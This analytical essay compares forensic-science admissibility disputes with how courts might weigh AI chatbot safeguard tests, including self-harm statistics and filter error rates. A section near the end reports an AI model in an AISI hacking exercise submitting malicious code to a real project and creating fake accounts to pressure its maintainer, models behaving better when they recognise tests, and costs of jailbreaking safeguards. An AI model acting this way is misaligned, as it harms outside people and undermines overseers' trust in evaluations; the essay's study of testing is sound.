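The problem was the word “source”. American bullet makers mostly use lead from recycled car batteries, melted in large pots. One uniform batch can yield 12,000 to 35 million small-calibre bullets, and two batches may happen to have the same composition. A single box can hold bullets of up to 14 compositions, because manufacturers mix them in bins. Nobody had data on where the bullets were sold, so nobody knew how many people in the same town owned matching bullets. The FBI claimed a false match rate of 1 in 2,500, but that figure came from its own historical data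 and didn't measure how common matching bullets were in the town.

The committee would have let an examiner say that a match made it more likely that the bullets came from the same batch, but not say anything about a particular box or the probability that the bullet came from the defendant. The FBI permanently stopped using the test in September 2005, as it later confirmed (FBI, 2007). By January 2010 it had told prosecutors in 187 cases that its experts had made claims the science did not support, and courts had overturned at least three convictions, according to the Innocence Project's *Three Freed, and FBI Continues to Review Ballistic Cases* (2010).

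This is probably the easiest mistake to repeat with AI, because the numbers look so solid. OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals to help in Adam Raine's chats may be as exact as the FBI's antimony readings. A developer may also correctly measure that its model refuses 99% of the requests in a test set. To conclude from this that teenagers are safe, its expert needs separate evidence about how the test requests compare with what teenagers write, and about what happens after a refusal. Cross-examining the expert on the 99% figure would miss the weak point, which is the inference from the test result to teenagers' safety.

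### Bite marks

Bite mark analysis depended on the assumptions that people's front teeth differ enough to identify them and that skin records the differences faithfully. PCAST found few studies of whether examiners could identify a biter, and none with an adequate design. In those studies, examiners typically made false matches more than 10% of the time, and sometimes far more often. They could not even agree consistently on whether an injury was a human bite. NIST's review of the field, *Bitemark Analysis* (Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues, 2023), found no adequate support for either assumption, or for a third, that examiners can interpret the marks accurately.

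Courts' acceptance of bite-mark comparison rested largely on a California murder case, *People v. Marx* (1975). The victim had a deep and unusually clear bite on her nose, and the appeals court admitted the dentists' testimony partly because jurors could look at the models and photographs for themselves. Later courts cited *Marx*, and then one another, when they admitted testimony about much fainter marks. The New Jersey judges in *Pickett* objected to courts relying on one another's rulings in the same way in cases about DNA software.

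A ruling on an AI safeguard could spread the same way. If one judge admits a company's test of its chatbot, lawyers will cite the decision in the next case, and by then the company may have replaced the model. The second judge should find out which version the first ruling concerned and whether anyone had challenged the test.

### Fingerprints, firearms and the “inconclusive” answer

Two large studies had tested fingerprint examiners, and the PCAST report accepted their method as foundationally valid. But the studies did not support examiners' long-standing claim that their error rate was zero or close to it. In the FBI's study, about one in 604 conclusive answers on prints from different people was a false match. In a study by another crime laboratory, it was one in 24. Allowing for chance, the true rates could have been as high as one in 306 and one in 18.

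FBI scientists also found that examiners often changed the features they had marked on a crime scene fingerprint after seeing the suspect's. PCAST wants examiners to finish and record their analysis of the crime scene print before they look at the suspect's. People who label conversations for a safeguard test need a similar rule, because seeing the filter's score may bias them toward agreeing with it.

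Firearms examiners, who compare the marks a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases, had run many studies of their own. Most were seriously flawed because they used closed-set tests, in which the gun that fired each bullet is always among the choices, so the examiner can pick the nearest match or work by elimination. PCAST (2017), in an addendum to its report, estimated that such tests had understated false matches and inconclusive answers by a factor of more than 100. A safeguard test is similarly easy if every harmful request is blatant, or if the requests come from the same collection the company used to train the filter.

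PCAST found one well-designed firearms study, which the Ames Laboratory in Iowa had run for the Defense Department in 2014. The 218 examiners made 2,178 comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns. They correctly excluded a match in 1,421 of these and wrongly declared one in 22. In the other 735 they answered “inconclusive”. The error rate depends almost entirely on what one does with those:

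| Treatment of the 735 inconclusive answers | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 22 of 1,443, or 1.5% |
| Count them as correct | 22 of 2,178, or 1.0% |
| Count them as errors | 757 of 2,178, or 34.8% |

PCAST left out inconclusive answers, which gives its figure of 1 in 66. Many examiners defend the second method because they consider "inconclusive" an honest answer when the marks are poor, and one that does not lead to a conviction. Some laboratories also forbid examiners to exclude a gun of the right type on the basis of fine marks alone, so some of the inconclusive answers reflect policy. Critics reply that people who know they are being tested can avoid errors by declining the hard questions, and may answer more of them in real cases. An innocent suspect also loses evidence in his favor when the examiner fails to exclude his gun. It is also suspicious that the examiners answered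 "inconclusive" for a third of the comparisons between different guns but for only about 1% of the comparisons involving the same gun.

Counting every inconclusive answer as an error seems wrong because it penalizes caution, and ignoring them all seems wrong because it rewards anyone who answers only easy questions. A court should see all three figures. A second study, by the Ames Laboratory and the FBI, also produced false match rates below 1%, again with many inconclusive answers. Maryland's highest court considered both studies in *Abruquah v. State* (2023). It held that an examiner should not have told a jury that bullets came from the defendant's gun, though he could have said the marks were consistent with it. The hair cases make it doubtful that this wording protects a defendant much unless the jury also hears the error rates.

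Safeguard tests have inconclusive results as well. A chatbot may give a crisis line number and then answer the dangerous question, two reviewers may disagree about whether a reply was harmful, or the system may time out. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 dangerous conversations, the filter stops 900 and misses 20, and the reviewers cannot agree on the other 80. The miss rate is 2% if the 80 count as successes and 10% if they count as failures. The testers should decide how to count inconclusive results before they see the results, and the expert should report the 80 separately.

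### DNA mixtures and the limits of a validation

PCAST thought probabilistic genotyping was a great improvement on human judgment, but only within the range researchers had tested. In 2016, it said that range covered mixtures of DNA from up to three people, with at least 20% of the DNA coming from the person of interest.

A murder case in upstate New York fell far outside the validated range. Prosecutors accused Oral Hillary, a former college soccer coach, of killing a 12-year-old boy, Garrett Phillips, in 2011. A sample from the boy's body might have contained a trace of Hillary's DNA, amounting to about 1% of the mixture. The result from the DNA analysis program STRmix supported the prosecution, but the result from its rival TrueAllele did not. In August 2016 the judge excluded the STRmix result because of inadequate validation, and Hillary was later acquitted. For so small a trace, the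 choice of program could have determined whether the evidence supported the prosecution, though the disagreement does not prove that STRmix was wrong.

PCAST then met the developers of both programs. John Buckleton of STRmix agreed that they should test their software on different kinds of mixture. Mark Perlin of TrueAllele argued that this was unnecessary, because his method could not, mathematically, implicate the wrong person. PCAST was not persuaded. The mathematics is sound, but the program also relies on assumptions about how DNA profiles behave, and only tests can show whether those are right. An AI developer that says a harmful answer is impossible because a filter checks every reply is making a similar argument, which holds only if the filter recognises harm.

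Buckleton and his colleagues gave a fuller answer in 2018, when they published the combined results of 31 laboratories that had tested STRmix on 2,825 mixtures of DNA from three to six people. The program gave weaker results as the number of people rose and the amount of DNA fell, as it should when the evidence is poorer. The study answered much of PCAST's criticism, although developers of STRmix led it and laboratories that use the program supplied the data.

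In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), a federal appeals court had to decide how much of this to require. Michigan police had found a pistol in a chest in the home of Daniel Gissantaner, who was not allowed to own a gun. The pistol carried DNA from three people. STRmix calculated that one of them had contributed only 7% of the DNA, and that the DNA result was 49 million times more likely if that person was Gissantaner. The trial judge excluded the evidence as unreliable, but the appeals court reversed her. It relied partly on a study comparing DNA mixtures with the DNA of about 300,000 people known not to have contributed to them. STRmix had wrongly favoured including these people just under 1% of the time.

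An average over many mixtures can hide worse results for very small contributions, and 7% is well below PCAST's limit. But most of the false inclusions in the study had low scores, and 49 million is very high, so the court had a reasonable basis for letting a jury hear the evidence. An expert who defends a safeguard outside its tested range should be able to offer comparable evidence, such as results showing that the filter's mistakes cluster near its threshold and that the message in question scored far from it.

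NIST has also reviewed the methods that laboratories use for mixtures and very small samples. In a 2021 draft, its scientists concluded that too little data was public for outsiders to assess the methods' reliability. Laboratories had done plenty of validation but had often published only summaries. This is consistent with *Gissantaner*, because a method can be good enough to admit even if outsiders cannot fully check it. But it suggests that a developer that wants to rely on its own unpublished tests should have to give the other side's expert the individual results, including the failures.

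### The objections to PCAST

The Justice Department criticized the PCAST report on the day it appeared, saying it had overlooked numerous suitable studies. PCAST invited the department and everyone else to name them. It received 26 responses citing more than 400 papers, most of which it had already reviewed, and none filled the gaps the report had identified. In December 2016 the department said it had no further studies to offer. The complaint was therefore unfounded at the time, though researchers have since tested firearms examiners and DNA software much more.

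Amie Ely, who directed an ethics centre at the training institute for state attorneys general, also advised prosecutors that the PCAST report did not legally bind them or any court. PCAST had acknowledged this by leaving admissibility to judges. Under *Daubert*, a judge may admit a method that falls short of PCAST's criteria and let the other side challenge it before the jury.

Many practitioners questioned whether black-box studies were necessary. A committee of fingerprint specialists compared their work to medicine, where doctors often rely on experience when they have no studies. PCAST replied that patients consent to treatment and that doctors, unlike expert witnesses, need not satisfy Rule 702. Hair specialists conceded that nobody knew their error rate but denied that this made their field less scientific. PCAST thought it did. The fingerprint committee argued more persuasively that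 focusing too much on counting errors could draw resources away from research into why examiners make them. PCAST agreed, at least for methods that had already passed a proper test.

Some critics applied PCAST's standards to its own report and complained that it had not been peer-reviewed. The complaint was fair, but it did not supply any missing data.

The Justice Department made a more serious objection in 2021, arguing that no single error rate fits every examiner and laboratory. The Ames study supports this, because five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false matches. An average overstates the risk from most examiners and badly understates it for a few. The remedy is to test the examiner in the case as well as the method. A safeguard's average error rate can mislead in the same way if it works well in English and poorly in Spanish, so an expert should report results for the language,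 age group and type of conversation at issue.

### Where the comparison breaks

A 2011 study of fingerprint examiners is still informative because fingerprint ridges do not change as examiners get better at reading them. People who want a chatbot to do something harmful, however, change their wording once they learn what the filter catches, so a safeguard that stopped every prompt in last year's test may fail against methods that users have invented since. Some of the testing therefore has to be adaptive, with testers changing their approach in response to what the safeguard does.

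The product can also change every week, and each change may alter the error rate. Singh and Devi (2026), in *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials*, raise this problem about AI tools that the police use, and add that courts often do not know what data the developer tested them on. PCAST wanted several independent studies, ideally in scientific journals, but the developer might replace the tested version before the studies appeared. Judges could more realistically ask for independent validation of the test procedure, and then for new results whenever the product changes in a way that matters to the case.

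Safeguard researchers also do not always have a true answer to compare results with. Fingerprint researchers know which finger left a print because they collected it. Whether a conversation was dangerous enough to stop is partly a judgment, and careful reviewers may disagree. A safeguard study should therefore report how often its reviewers agreed with one another, because their level of agreement limits how precisely anyone can measure a filter's accuracy.

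Mistakes also have different consequences. PCAST worried mainly about false matches, which can send an innocent person to prison, and it wrote only about criminal trials, where excluding bad evidence usually protects the defendant. In an injury suit, a miss is normally the more important error, and either side may offer doubtful science. If a judge requires the parents of an injured teenager to produce several published studies that only the company could have carried out, their case may end before trial.

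In one respect, safeguards are much easier to test than forensic examiners. If a developer has kept the old model and filter, an expert can still run ten thousand conversations through them. The Ames researchers had to recruit 218 examiners and send them cartridge cases, and nobody can now find out how accurate a particular hair examiner was in 1985.

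## Reading the results of safeguard tests

When the parents' expert tests the injured teenager's old chatbot, her result will depend on which requests she picks. The filter may stop nearly all blatant requests but often miss subtle ones. A test using either kind could give an accurate result, so the judge needs to know how she chose the requests and what she counted as a failure.

### How a developer tests a safeguard

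Testers begin with written rules for what the chatbot should and should not do. For self-harm, the rules might forbid instructions and require a crisis line number whenever a user describes a plan. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests AI models and the measures meant to stop people misusing them. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends stating the problem clearly, for the same reason that a court needs a precise claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds that a developer should state the conditions under which its conclusion holds, such as who can use the product and which safety measures are running.

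The testers then collect harmful requests, which may come from real conversations, from specialists such as psychiatrists, or from another AI model. To measure false alarms, they also need harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, such as one from a nurse asking about warning signs or a student writing about a poet who killed herself.

Testers run each request through the product several times, with the same instructions, filters and settings that users get. Human reviewers or a second language model then grade the answers against the rules. A model can grade thousands of answers for the price of a few hours of a psychiatrist's time, so developers use one for most large tests.

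The results should include both the miss rate and the false alarm rate. Suppose a filter misses 30 of 1,000 harmful requests, or 3%, and blocks 50 of 1,000 harmless ones, or 5%. In real use, harmless messages are far more common than harmful ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thinking. At that rate, a million messages would include 500 that the filter should stop. It would catch 485 of them but also block about 50,000 harmless messages, so 99 of every 100 blocked messages would be harmless. Companies usually avoid this by raising the threshold for blocking, which lets more dangerous messages through. An expert who proposes a stricter setting should therefore estimate how many false alarms it would cause at the frequencies found in real use.

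In the last stage, the testers stop working from a list and adapt to each refusal, as a determined user would. This measures how much effort it takes to get past the safeguard, which a fixed list cannot do. In October 2026 AISI reported on one safeguard for AI models of proteins, removing dangerous material from the training data. It found the method effective and selective, but not necessarily durable if someone trains the model further. A court should also ask about durability, because a safeguard with low miss and false alarm rates may still be easy to undo.

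Developers choose most of these details themselves. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across companies. Two companies that each report a score of 95% may have run tests of very different difficulty.

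### OpenAI's figures on suicide and self-harm

In October 2025, OpenAI published test results for an update to GPT-5, then the default model in ChatGPT. Four of its figures concern suicide and self-harm:

| What OpenAI measured | Result | Who graded the answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 difficult conversations | 91% complied with OpenAI's rules, up from 77% for the August version | Software |
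| 630 answers in difficult conversations | 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o | Mental health clinicians |
| Real conversations on ChatGPT | An estimated 65% fewer answers that did not fully comply | OpenAI does not say |
| Difficult long conversations | Over 95% "reliability" | OpenAI does not say |

The first figure comes from conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to make the model fail, so that it could see where to improve. OpenAI warns that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic", meaning ordinary use. The figure therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT fails 9% of suicidal users, and a company lawyer would be wrong to tell a jury that it responds properly to the other 91%.

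The failure rate among users depends on what share of real conversations are as hard as those in the test. Suppose the model fails in 9% of hard conversations and 0.1% of easier ones. If 2% of conversations with suicidal users are hard, it fails in about 0.3% of them overall. If half are hard, it fails in about 4.6%, even though its test score is the same.

That difference could affect tens of thousands of people a week. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In February 2026 it reported more than 900 million weekly users, so the same share would be about 1.35 million people a week. If each had one such conversation, the safeguard would fail for fewer than 4,000 of them at the lower failure rate and more than 60,000 at the higher one.

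It is also unclear what counted as success. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to the company's published report on the model's safety tests, describes how a language model grades each answer by checking whether it contains anything that OpenAI's policies forbid. The public announcement calls the passing answers "compliant with our desired behaviors", which sounds more demanding. Yet the two documents give the same scores, apart from rounding, for psychosis and mania and for emotional reliance on the chatbot. "Desired" may therefore mean only "not forbidden", in which case an answer could perhaps pass without mentioning a crisis line.

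The self-harm scores in the announcement and the system card don't match. The system card scores conversations about a user's intent separately from requests for instructions. The August model scored 87.4% on the first and 80.5% on the second. No average of those scores can be as low as the 77% in the announcement, so OpenAI must have used a different set of conversations, a different standard or a different way of combining the results. The explanation may be simple, but an expert who relies on the 77% and the 91% should be able to give it.

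The system card's results show how much a score depends on the choice of requests. The updated model scored 80.0% on ordinary requests for help with non-violent illegal acts, but 95.7% on a test of prompts about non-violent crime that included known methods of bypassing safeguards. Those methods surely didn't make the model safer, so the second test probably started from easier requests. Tests of that second kind covered four subjects, which did not include self-harm.

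The clinicians' figure may interest the Raine parents most, because Adam used GPT-4o. It implies that GPT-4o gave undesired answers about twice as often as the updated GPT-5. But OpenAI did not publish the rates, so the 52% reduction could be from 40% to 19%, which would suggest that the older model was badly flawed, or from 4% to 2%. OpenAI also did not explain how it divided the 630 answers between the two models.

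The estimate from real conversations comes closest to what a court would want to know, but it too lacks a starting rate. It also depends on software to find the relevant conversations, and OpenAI acknowledges that such software flags some harmless conversations and misses some dangerous ones. If the software misses the same subtle conversations that ChatGPT handles badly, the estimate leaves out the worst failures.

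### Long conversations

In August 2025, the month Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the company's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It explained that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many more messages. OpenAI added that its filters had failed to block some content because they rated it as less serious than it was.

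A test of single messages would not detect the first problem. The parents can quote OpenAI's statement to support their claim that the design was defective, although OpenAI didn't say in it how often the safeguards weakened or when the company found out.

OpenAI's next two reports show how hard it is to track progress on this. The October 2025 figure of over 95% came from a new set of long conversations that OpenAI had chosen because they were likely to cause failures. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had "improved by 50%". That would be impossible if the earlier model had already responded safely 95% of the time, because the share of safe responses can grow by half only if it starts at two thirds or less.

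OpenAI may have meant that failures fell by half. Otherwise the May test must have been much harder than the October one, and the 95% applied to a particular set of conversations rather than to long conversations in general. A plaintiff's lawyer should ask for the test conversations and the scores before and after each update.

The May update also gave ChatGPT short notes about warning signs in a user's earlier conversations. On tests that spread the signs over several conversations, safe responses about suicide and self-harm improved by 39%, but OpenAI again did not give the starting rate. To check whether the notes harmed ordinary chats, OpenAI compared answers with and without them and found no meaningful preference. This is reassuring about quality, but it does not measure the false alarm rate, which is how often the chatbot treated a harmless user as a danger.

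### What a perfect score leaves possible

A company may report that its safeguard stopped every harmful request in a test. How much this proves depends on the number of requests. If the safeguard fails with probability *p* on each one, and the trials are independent, the probability of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Statisticians usually look for the value of *p* that would make such a clean result happen only 5% of the time:

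> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/*n*

This value is the 95% upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still plausible after the test. If the true rate were any higher, a test of that length would have found at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

| Trials with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million harmful requests at that rate |
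|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

An expert who has run 300 trials without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of 1%, or 10,000 failures per million harmful requests. The actual rate may be far lower, even zero, but 300 trials are too few to show it. A single failure in those trials would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%.

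The same formula gives the size of test needed for a particular claim. The invented claim about Grok is that fewer than 1 in 1,000 people who ask for an undressed image obtain one, even if they reword the request up to ten times. The claim counts people, so each trial is one simulated user who makes eleven requests. The testers would need 2,995 simulated users who all fail to get an image, or about 33,000 requests. That is too many to type by hand, but an automated test could manage it easily. If the testers expected the safeguard to fail a few times, they would need more simulated users.

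The formula is valid only if each trial provides new information, and the trials in a test set often don't. A tester may write ten requests and have software produce thirty variations of each. If the variations of a request always succeed or fail together, the tester has effectively run ten trials, not 300, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%.

Real test sets usually fall between those extremes. A common approximation divides the number of requests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of variations in each group and *r* measures how alike their results are, from 0 to 1. With thirty variations and an *r* of 0.5, 300 requests provide about as much information as 19 independent ones, and the bound is about 14%. The expert can't estimate *r* from a test with no failures, because every result is the same. The expert has to justify a value from other tests or, more simply, write requests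 that differ from one another. Even then, the bound covers only users and requests like those in the test.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt to get past a safeguard has a 1% chance of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

However, a person's repeated attempts are not independent, because people learn from each refusal. If the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 43%, compared with about 10% if every attempt has a 1% chance. People also share what works, so after one person finds a weakness, the next may need only one attempt.

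Assuming that repeated attempts are independent can make a safeguard look worse than it is. If the same 1% of requests always get through and the other 99% never do, somebody who repeats one request a hundred times has only a 1% chance of getting through. To find out whether the same requests always get through, the expert should run each request many times and report its results separately, because an average over the whole test would hide differences between requests.

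A suicidal teenager may send a chatbot hundreds of messages about suicide without trying to defeat its safeguards. A failure rate per message is of little use for judging his risk. The expert should run whole conversations of realistic length and report the share in which the chatbot gave at least one harmful answer.

### When the grader makes mistakes

A test records only the failures that its grader detects. If a grader catches 80% of failures and never marks a good answer as bad, 40 recorded failures imply about 50 actual ones, because 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50. If the same grader records no failures in 300 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.2%, rather than the 1% that a perfect grader would give.

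False alarms by the grader push the estimate the other way. Imagine that the 40 recorded failures came from a test of 1,000 answers, and that the grader also marks 2% of good answers as failures. The correction is:

> true failure rate = (recorded rate − grader's false alarm rate) ÷ (share of failures caught − grader's false alarm rate)

This gives (0.04 − 0.02) ÷ (0.80 − 0.02), or about 2.6%. The safeguard would then have failed about 26 times, not 50. When real failures are rare, even a small false alarm rate can account for half of the recorded failures.

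To measure the grader's errors, people have to check a sample of its decisions, including answers that it passed. This can require a large sample. In the example with 50 actual failures, the grader passed 960 answers, including ten failures. If reviewers checked 100 of the 960 at random, they would expect to find about one failure. They might easily find none and conclude that the grader misses nothing. OpenAI's system card gives no error rate for its automated graders, so nobody outside the company can correct the 91% figure for grading errors.

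The people who check the grader may also disagree with one another. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement is due to chance. If two clinicians each approved 80% of answers at random, they would agree 68% of the time. Because raters disagree this much, an expert should treat small differences between two models' scores with caution.

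### Differences between the test and real use

A test shows how one version of a product behaved on one set of requests. OpenAI compared the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5, released seven weeks apart, and its automated score for self-harm changed by 14 percentage points. A test of either version would have been a poor guide to the other. The problem is worse for a company that builds a chatbot on another developer's model. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that the developer may update the model without notice. The company could then be citing a test of a product it no longer sells.

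Safeguard tests also often cover languages other than English poorly. A model learns to refuse from examples, and if most of them are in English, it may recognise danger less reliably in Vietnamese or in a mixture of Spanish and English. Translating an English test only partly closes this gap in testing, because people in different cultures talk about suicide in different ways, often indirectly. OpenAI did not break down its October figures by language or age. If the injured teenager wrote in Spanish, a jury can learn almost nothing from those figures about how the chatbot was likely to treat him.

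The safeguards in the test may also differ from those in the finished product. Researchers often switch some off to study the underlying model, which may make the product look worse than it is. Before comparing any figures, the expert should list which safeguards were running in the test and which were running for the person who was hurt.

### Models that recognise a test

Some AI models behave better when they detect that they are being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and AISI warns that it can make test results unreliable.

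In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in its own laboratory. The model had to retrieve data from a simulated network, and it had internet access. Mythos 5 went outside the exercise and submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that nobody was harmed. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs, and that the test ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic deploys with its generally released models. The result therefore doesn't measure how often those models fail as customers use them.

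In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models through them to find out how common such behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did.

This looks like a large improvement, but the researchers could not be sure. They read the reasoning that each model wrote while it worked and found that Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of whether it respects its limits. Anthropic's newer models considered this much more often, so they may have become better behaved or only better at spotting the test.

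A model's suspicions can also make it look worse. If it decides the people in an exercise are not real, it may do things it would not do to real people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it wrote that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore found its test results hard to interpret. They still advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation, because some models also think this in real use.

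These were all hacking exercises, and they do not show that any chatbot treats a suicidal user better when it detects signs of a test. But an expert should allow for that possibility when designing a test. If a supposed teenager states his age, his plan and his state of mind in three tidy sentences, a person would recognise the conversation as a test, and a model may well do so too. An expert would do better to replay real conversations, with the users' permission or under a protective order, and compare the results with the developer's logs. If the model performs much better in the test than in the logs, it may be recognising the test, although the test may also just be easier.

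The expert can look for signs that the model recognised the test in its written reasoning, if the developer provides it, but that is not enough. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of its behaviour 45% of the time, though it had raised the idea itself in only 2% of runs. An earlier AISI study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), checked directly whether models could tell its tests from real use. An expert could do the same with a mixture of test conversations and real ones. Recognition is less of a worry with a simple filter that only scores each message, because the filter does not reason about its situation.

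### Skilled testers, cost and delay

Skilled people who adapt their approach often defeat safeguards that have passed fixed tests. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI compared the safeguards of four leading models by estimating what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI's testers defeated the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. They did not defeat those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol within the limits of the test, but a better-funded group might.

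Developers can reply that a safeguard can be useful even if some users get past it. Many people who would misuse a chatbot will give up after a few refusals, and those who continue leave a record that the company can act on. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time and the company bans an account after five attempts, a user has about a 5% chance of success before losing the account. He would need twenty accounts to make a hundred attempts, which would give him a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of this reasoning, in which a developer estimates the effort needed to get past its safeguards, and then how much misuse that effort would deter.

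The reply is good, and a court that ignored it would hold developers to a standard that no lock or seat belt could meet. But its strength depends on who the user is. A cost of three hundred dollars may stop a bored teenager, but it will not stop an organised group that wants a weapon. The cost can also fall sharply once someone publishes a working method, so an estimate from July may be wrong by December. A suicidal user, unlike an attacker, does not weigh the cost of another attempt to get past the safeguard. Delay may still help him, since a crisis can pass, but only if the chatbot directs him to other people in the meantime.

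A developer that relies on this argument claims less than one that says its safeguards prevent harm. To prove its claim, the developer would need to show how long skilled testers took, how much they spent, how many of them failed, and how quickly its staff noticed the testers. If the developer told the public only that its chatbot refuses dangerous requests, evidence that an attacker could overcome the refusals for $300 may help the other side more.

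## How American courts measured internet filters

In two trials in Philadelphia, judges had to decide from rival statistics how well web filters worked. Parents and libraries used these programs to block pornography. The judges called a filter's misses underblocking and its false alarms overblocking. These cases are the closest precedent for AI safeguards, because no reported American ruling on an AI safeguard goes into comparable detail.

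The 2002 trial concerned the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA), which required public libraries that took federal money for internet access to install filters that block obscene images, child pornography and, for minors, images harmful to them. A group of libraries, readers and web publishers sued, basing their case mainly on the filters' false alarms. They argued that filters also block a great deal of lawful material, so any library that obeyed the law would violate its readers' right to free speech.

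The 2006 trial concerned the Child Online Protection Act (COPA), which made it a crime for commercial websites to let minors see sexually explicit material that was harmful to them. The penalty was up to $50,000 and six months in prison, though a site could defend itself by showing it had asked for a credit card or other proof of age. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argued that filters at home would protect children while restricting adults less. Corn-Revere recounts in *Ashcroft v. ACLU II* that the Supreme Court voted five to four in 2004 to keep the law on hold and sent the case back for trial. The government then had to prove that filters would protect children less well than the law, so misses became the more important error.

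The government defended filters in 2002 and attacked them in 2006, while the ACLU did the opposite. In an explanation published by the ACLU of Northern California, one of its lawyers, Chris Hansen, distinguished between a parent choosing a filter and a government imposing one. The legal distinction is fair, but it gave each side a reason to prefer different statistics about the same products.

### The library case

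The challengers' main technical witness was Benjamin Edelman, a Harvard student who also worked at the university's internet research centre. He collected more than 500,000 web addresses, mostly from parts of the Yahoo directory that had nothing to do with sex, such as "Government", and ran them through four leading filters. He found 6,777 addresses that at least one filter blocked. They included a Buddhist nun's home page, a Christian orphanage in Honduras and the site of a town official in Massachusetts.

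Joseph Janes, who taught library science, then had reviewers check a random sample of 699 pages from the list. They judged that a librarian might recommend 474 of them, or 68%. The rest had no value to a library or had disappeared from the web.

Edelman's list was not a random sample of the web, so Janes's margin of error of 2.8 percentage points applied only to the pages on the list. Dividing 6,777 by 500,000 does not give a false alarm rate either, because Edelman chose the addresses, added and removed some at the request of the challengers' lawyers, and counted a page if at least one of the four filters blocked it.

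A list like this can prove that errors exist and set a minimum for their number. In *American Library Association v. United States*, Chief Judge Becker (2002), writing for a three-judge panel, used it mostly in that way. The judges found that the filters had wrongly blocked at least a few thousand of the pages. They inferred that the true number was many times higher, because Edelman had tested only about one in 4,000 of the web's two billion pages. This was enough for the challengers, who needed to show only that filters blocked a substantial amount of lawful speech. But the list could not show how often the filters failed, just as Offlimits's video could not show how often Grok failed.

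The list also shows how quickly a test can become unreliable once it is published. Edelman posted his results online in October 2001, and his records showed a visit from an employee of SurfControl, the maker of the filter Cyber Patrol. When he repeated the test a few months later, Cyber Patrol had unblocked 93% of the listed pages it had previously blocked. The judges reasonably took this as confirmation that the blocks had been mistakes, although they wrongly applied the 93% to the whole list, which included pages that only other filters had blocked. On a retest with the same list, Cyber Patrol would have seemed much more accurate even if the company had corrected only the pages Edelman had found. An AI developer can likewise correct a safeguard's responses to published prompts alone, so an expert who retests the safeguard needs new prompts.

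The government's expert, Cory Finnell, used the records of three public libraries. He and his staff looked at the sites that each library's filter had blocked and decided whether the filter company's own definitions covered them. They found mistakes in 53 of 836 blocked sites in Tacoma, Washington, or 6.3%. The error rate was 5.4% in Greenville, South Carolina, and 14.6% in Westerville, Ohio. Finnell's sites were ones that library users had tried to visit. Two other experts, one on each side, had compiled test lists from search terms they chose themselves, and the judges preferred Finnell's method.

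The judges still treated Finnell's figures as minimums. He had kept no copies of the pages, so nobody could check his decisions. He counted each blocked site once, no matter how many people were denied access to it, and people who knew about the filter may have avoided borderline sites. The challengers used his numbers anyway, and in its proposed findings the ACLU cited him as proof that even the government's expert had found many wrongly blocked sites.

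Finnell made a worse mistake when he estimated misses. He sampled 254 sites that the Greenville filter had let through, found three that it should have blocked, and reported a rate of 1.2%. To get the miss rate, he should have divided the misses by all the sites that belonged in a blocked category. The judges gave the example of an imaginary log of 1,010 sites, ten of them pornographic, in which the filter misses two of the ten. The miss rate is 20%, but Finnell's method would divide the two misses by the 1,002 sites that the filter let through and get 0.2%. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it reviewed the conversations that its filter had let through, found that 0.2% were dangerous, and told a court that the filter misses 0.2% of dangerous conversations.

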